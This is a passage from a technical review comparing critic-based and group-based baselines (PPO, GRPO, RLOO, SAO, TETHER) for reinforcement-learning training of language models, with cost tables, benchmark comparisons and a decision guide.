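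In a separate simulation, Hou and colleagues changed the preferred writing style partway through training. The critic adjusted faster than a running average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old preference.

GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. Hou and colleagues' published experiments stop at 30 billion, so they don't measure how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2. Tencent's *T1*, trained from the open Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, also samples one response per task and has no baseline other than the critic.

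### What each option costs

A full-size critic costs memory and arithmetic, while a group baseline costs several rollouts for every prompt.

Suppose training the policy on one response takes one unit of time, and training the critic takes one more. A rollout takes one unit if it is a short answer and perhaps nine if it involves a slow sandbox.

| Rollout cost | Total per response, no critic | Total per response, with critic | Cut in responses needed to break even |
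|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 17% |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 9% |

With 6,000 units and rollouts that take 4 units each, GRPO can train on 1,200 responses, or 150 prompts with eight responses each. With a critic, the same 6,000 units are enough for 1,000 responses, which can come from 1,000 different prompts. The critic has to remove enough noise, or the policy has to learn enough from the extra prompts, to make up for the 200 fewer responses. In the run that *Unlocking the Critic* timed, the critic would have to reduce the number of responses needed by about a quarter.

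This arithmetic ignores waiting, which can reverse the result. Bai and colleagues timed 500 steps of 128 responses each, with a 4-billion-parameter policy on the same eight GPUs:

| Method | GPUs for training + generation | Mathematics, hours | Mathematics with Python, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 + 4 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 2 + 6 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| Critic, one response per prompt | 4 + 4 | 31.8 | 35.5 |
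| Groups first, then critic | 4 + 4 | 28.9 | 33.1 |

The critic runs finished sooner even though they trained two networks. On plain mathematics, some of the difference may come from GRPO's responses, which grew longest late in training. In the Python runs, the single-response critic method ended with the longest responses but still finished at least four hours before GRPO, so waiting more likely explains the difference there.

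Memory limits can rule out a critic before speed becomes a concern. *T1*'s policy and critic take turns on the same GPUs, but each must still fit in 95 GiB per GPU, and the first plan ran out of memory in the critic. Slow attempts are also a problem, even with one response per task. *T1* launches 560 attempts, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest, which removes some of the hardest tasks from training.

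Some ways of getting values take less compute. *SAPO* (2026) trains one language model as both policy and value function, with one response per prompt, and reports matching PPO and outperforming GRPO in efficiency and stability. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on games such as 2048 and Sokoban, where a program can replay a position with very little compute. Its language model needs 3 to 6 seconds per move, so *ProAct* instead has a random player finish the game many times and averages the scores. The average estimates how well random play does from the position, which may be far below what the policy would score, but it is still a valid baseline because it depends only on the position.

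### Head-to-head results

The table compares group baselines with an existing critic method and with the critic method each paper proposes. Scores are percentages. Where a paper reports only curves, the table ranks the methods instead.

| Who ran it | Policy and task | Rollout budget | Existing critic method | Proposed method | Group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME | Up to 8,000 tokens per response | 5.6 (PPO) | 41.9 (VC-PPO) | 35.8 |
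| *VAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 8,192 responses per batch | 5 (PPO) | 60 | 50 (DAPO) |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics and science | A tenth of DeepSeek's steps | None | Slightly higher (plain PPO) | Slightly lower |
| *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* | Qwen3-4B-Base, seven mathematics tests | 64 prompts × 8 | 37.6 (PPO) | 45.6 (SP3O) | 39.3 |
| The same | Qwen3-8B-Base, same tests | 64 × 8 | 48.5 (PPO) | 50.5 (SP3O) | 47.9 |
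| Qi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, mathematics | Equal totals; 1 per prompt against 16 | Below BPCO | Highest (BPCO) | Below BPCO |
| *Le Critique* | Qwen3-4B, Reasoning Gym | 16 × 8 | Middle | Highest (privileged) | Lowest |
| The same | Qwen3-4B, CodeIO | 32 × 4 | Lowest | Highest (privileged) | Middle |
| The same | Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 16 × 4 | Lowest | Highest (privileged) | Middle |
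| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 with Python | 128 × 1 against 16 × 8 | 91.3 (VAPO) | 97.3 (SAO) | 93.5 |
| The same | Qwen3-30B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | The same | Not run | 29.8 (SAO) | 27.0 |
| Bai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024–2026 | 128 × 1 against 16 × 8 | 61.9 (SAO) | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| The same | Qwen3-4B, same tests with Python | The same | 63.2 (SAO) | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| The same | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, SWE-bench Verified | 256 × 1 against 32 × 8 | 25.4 (SAO) | 27.2 | 24.6 |
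| The same | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | The same | 53.2 (SAO) | 54.2 | 52.8 |

The proposed method does best in every row. This isn't very informative, since researchers tune their own method hardest and are more likely to publish when it wins. The existing critic methods do less well, beating the group baseline in five rows and trailing it in seven. But these results are also biased, because researchers proposing a better critic have little reason to tune the old one well. Hou and colleagues, for example, ran VAPO without the masking they used for GRPO, and VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps.

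The gaps between methods tend to shrink when other researchers rerun the comparisons. VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6.1 points on AIME in its own paper, but by no more than about 1 point across six mathematics tests when Shan and colleagues ran both. Bai and colleagues gave the critic only a brief warm-up in their version of SAO, so theirs is a test of SAO on a modest budget rather than a failed replication.

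Many of the differences are also small compared with the noise. On the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Bai and colleagues' SAO runs solved four more tasks than GRPO with one model and two more with the other. GSPO, another group method, solved two more than SAO with each model. On their 90 AIME problems, with 16 attempts each, sampling alone could produce a standard error of up to 1.8 points in the difference between two models, which is larger than either gap between SAO and GRPO. *Le Critique* averages two or three seeds, and most of the other rows seem to come from a single run.

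In the comparisons between single-response and group methods, the methods also differ in prompt variety, as they did in BPCO's. The SP3O runs avoid this by giving every method 64 prompts per batch. In those runs, plain PPO scored 1.7 points below GRPO with the smaller model and 0.6 points above it with the larger one. On six general reasoning tests, PPO scored 4.5 points below GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points below it with the larger one.

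Every policy in the table is a Qwen model or was distilled into one, and most of the tasks are mathematics. The case for critics on long agent tasks makes sense in theory, but only a handful of runs support it so far.

### TETHER

A developer doesn't have to choose one baseline outright. TETHER, the second method in *Le Critique*, blends RLOO's baseline with the critic's value at each token:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i + \rho\,V(s_{i,t}), \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = R_i - b_{i,t}$$

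At $\rho = 0$ this is RLOO, and at $\rho = 1$ it is an ordinary critic with $\lambda = 1$. After each batch, the code finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the rewards with the least squared error:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum (R_i-b_i)\,(V(s_{i,t})-b_i)}{\sum (V(s_{i,t})-b_i)^2}$$

It limits the result to between 0 and 1 and averages it with earlier batches, keeping 95 per cent of the old value each time. The new $\rho$ applies only to the next batch, because applying it to the current one would make the baseline depend on outcomes it is supposed to be independent of.

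Blending can beat both baselines because their errors partly cancel. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0. The group baseline is 0.5 for both, and the critic predicts 0.9 and 0.7. Each baseline has a total squared error of 0.5. The formula gives $\rho = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5$, so the blended baselines are 0.7 and 0.6, and the error falls to 0.45. EVPO switches entirely from one baseline to the other, so it can't reduce the error this way. It may still be better when batches are too small to estimate $\rho$ reliably.

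*Le Critique* tested TETHER on its three earlier tasks and on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs in which the model gets three attempts with feedback from the proof checker:

| Task | Compared with an ordinary critic | Compared with the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Better | Better |
| MiniF2F | Better | Better |
| CodeIO | Better | About equal |
| Sudoku | Better | Worse |

These are again training rewards. $\rho$ settled higher in Sudoku than in the other three tasks, so the critic was predicting rewards comparatively well, yet the ordinary critic did worst there. *Le Critique* suggests that the critic's poor early predictions had set the policy back. TETHER starts at $\rho = 0$ to avoid this, but it didn't fully close the gap. Another possible reason is that the formula minimises prediction error and ignores how strongly each token affects the gradient, so it doesn't always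 give the best baseline.

TETHER's drawback is that it uses compute on both the groups and the critic. It suits a team that already runs GRPO and has GPUs to spare.

### A decision guide

A team with a working GRPO system can test a critic without new rollouts before adding one to training. It can save the responses from a run, train a critic on those for some of the prompts, and compare the critic's squared error on the rest with that of the leave-one-out average. If the critic's error isn't lower at later positions in the response, the critic is unlikely to help enough to justify training it alongside groups, though it may still be useful for replacing them.

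| Situation | First choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, short responses, cheap rollouts | RLOO or GRPO with about eight responses | Better knowledge of difficulty would remove at most an eighth of the noise |
| Right-or-wrong reward, long reasoning, enough memory for two networks | A group baseline, then a critic if it passes the test above | Results are close, and a poorly trained critic loses |
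| Score from a judge or reward model | A group baseline | On Qi and colleagues' rubric task, BPCO learned faster but Dr. GRPO caught up |
| Long agent tasks with slow or uneven rollouts | A pretrained critic and one response per prompt | Nothing waits for a group, and the critic is cheap next to the rollouts |
| Only one response per prompt is possible | A critic | There is no group, and running averages did much worse |
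| Not enough memory for a second full-size network | A group baseline, or a small or shared critic | A full-size critic roughly doubles the memory for weights and optimiser |
| The environment can restart cheaply from any point | Monte Carlo values, as in VinePPO or *ProAct* | Extra continuations replace the critic |
| Nearly every prompt is always solved or never solved | Different prompts or a finer-grained reward | Neither baseline can create a missing signal |
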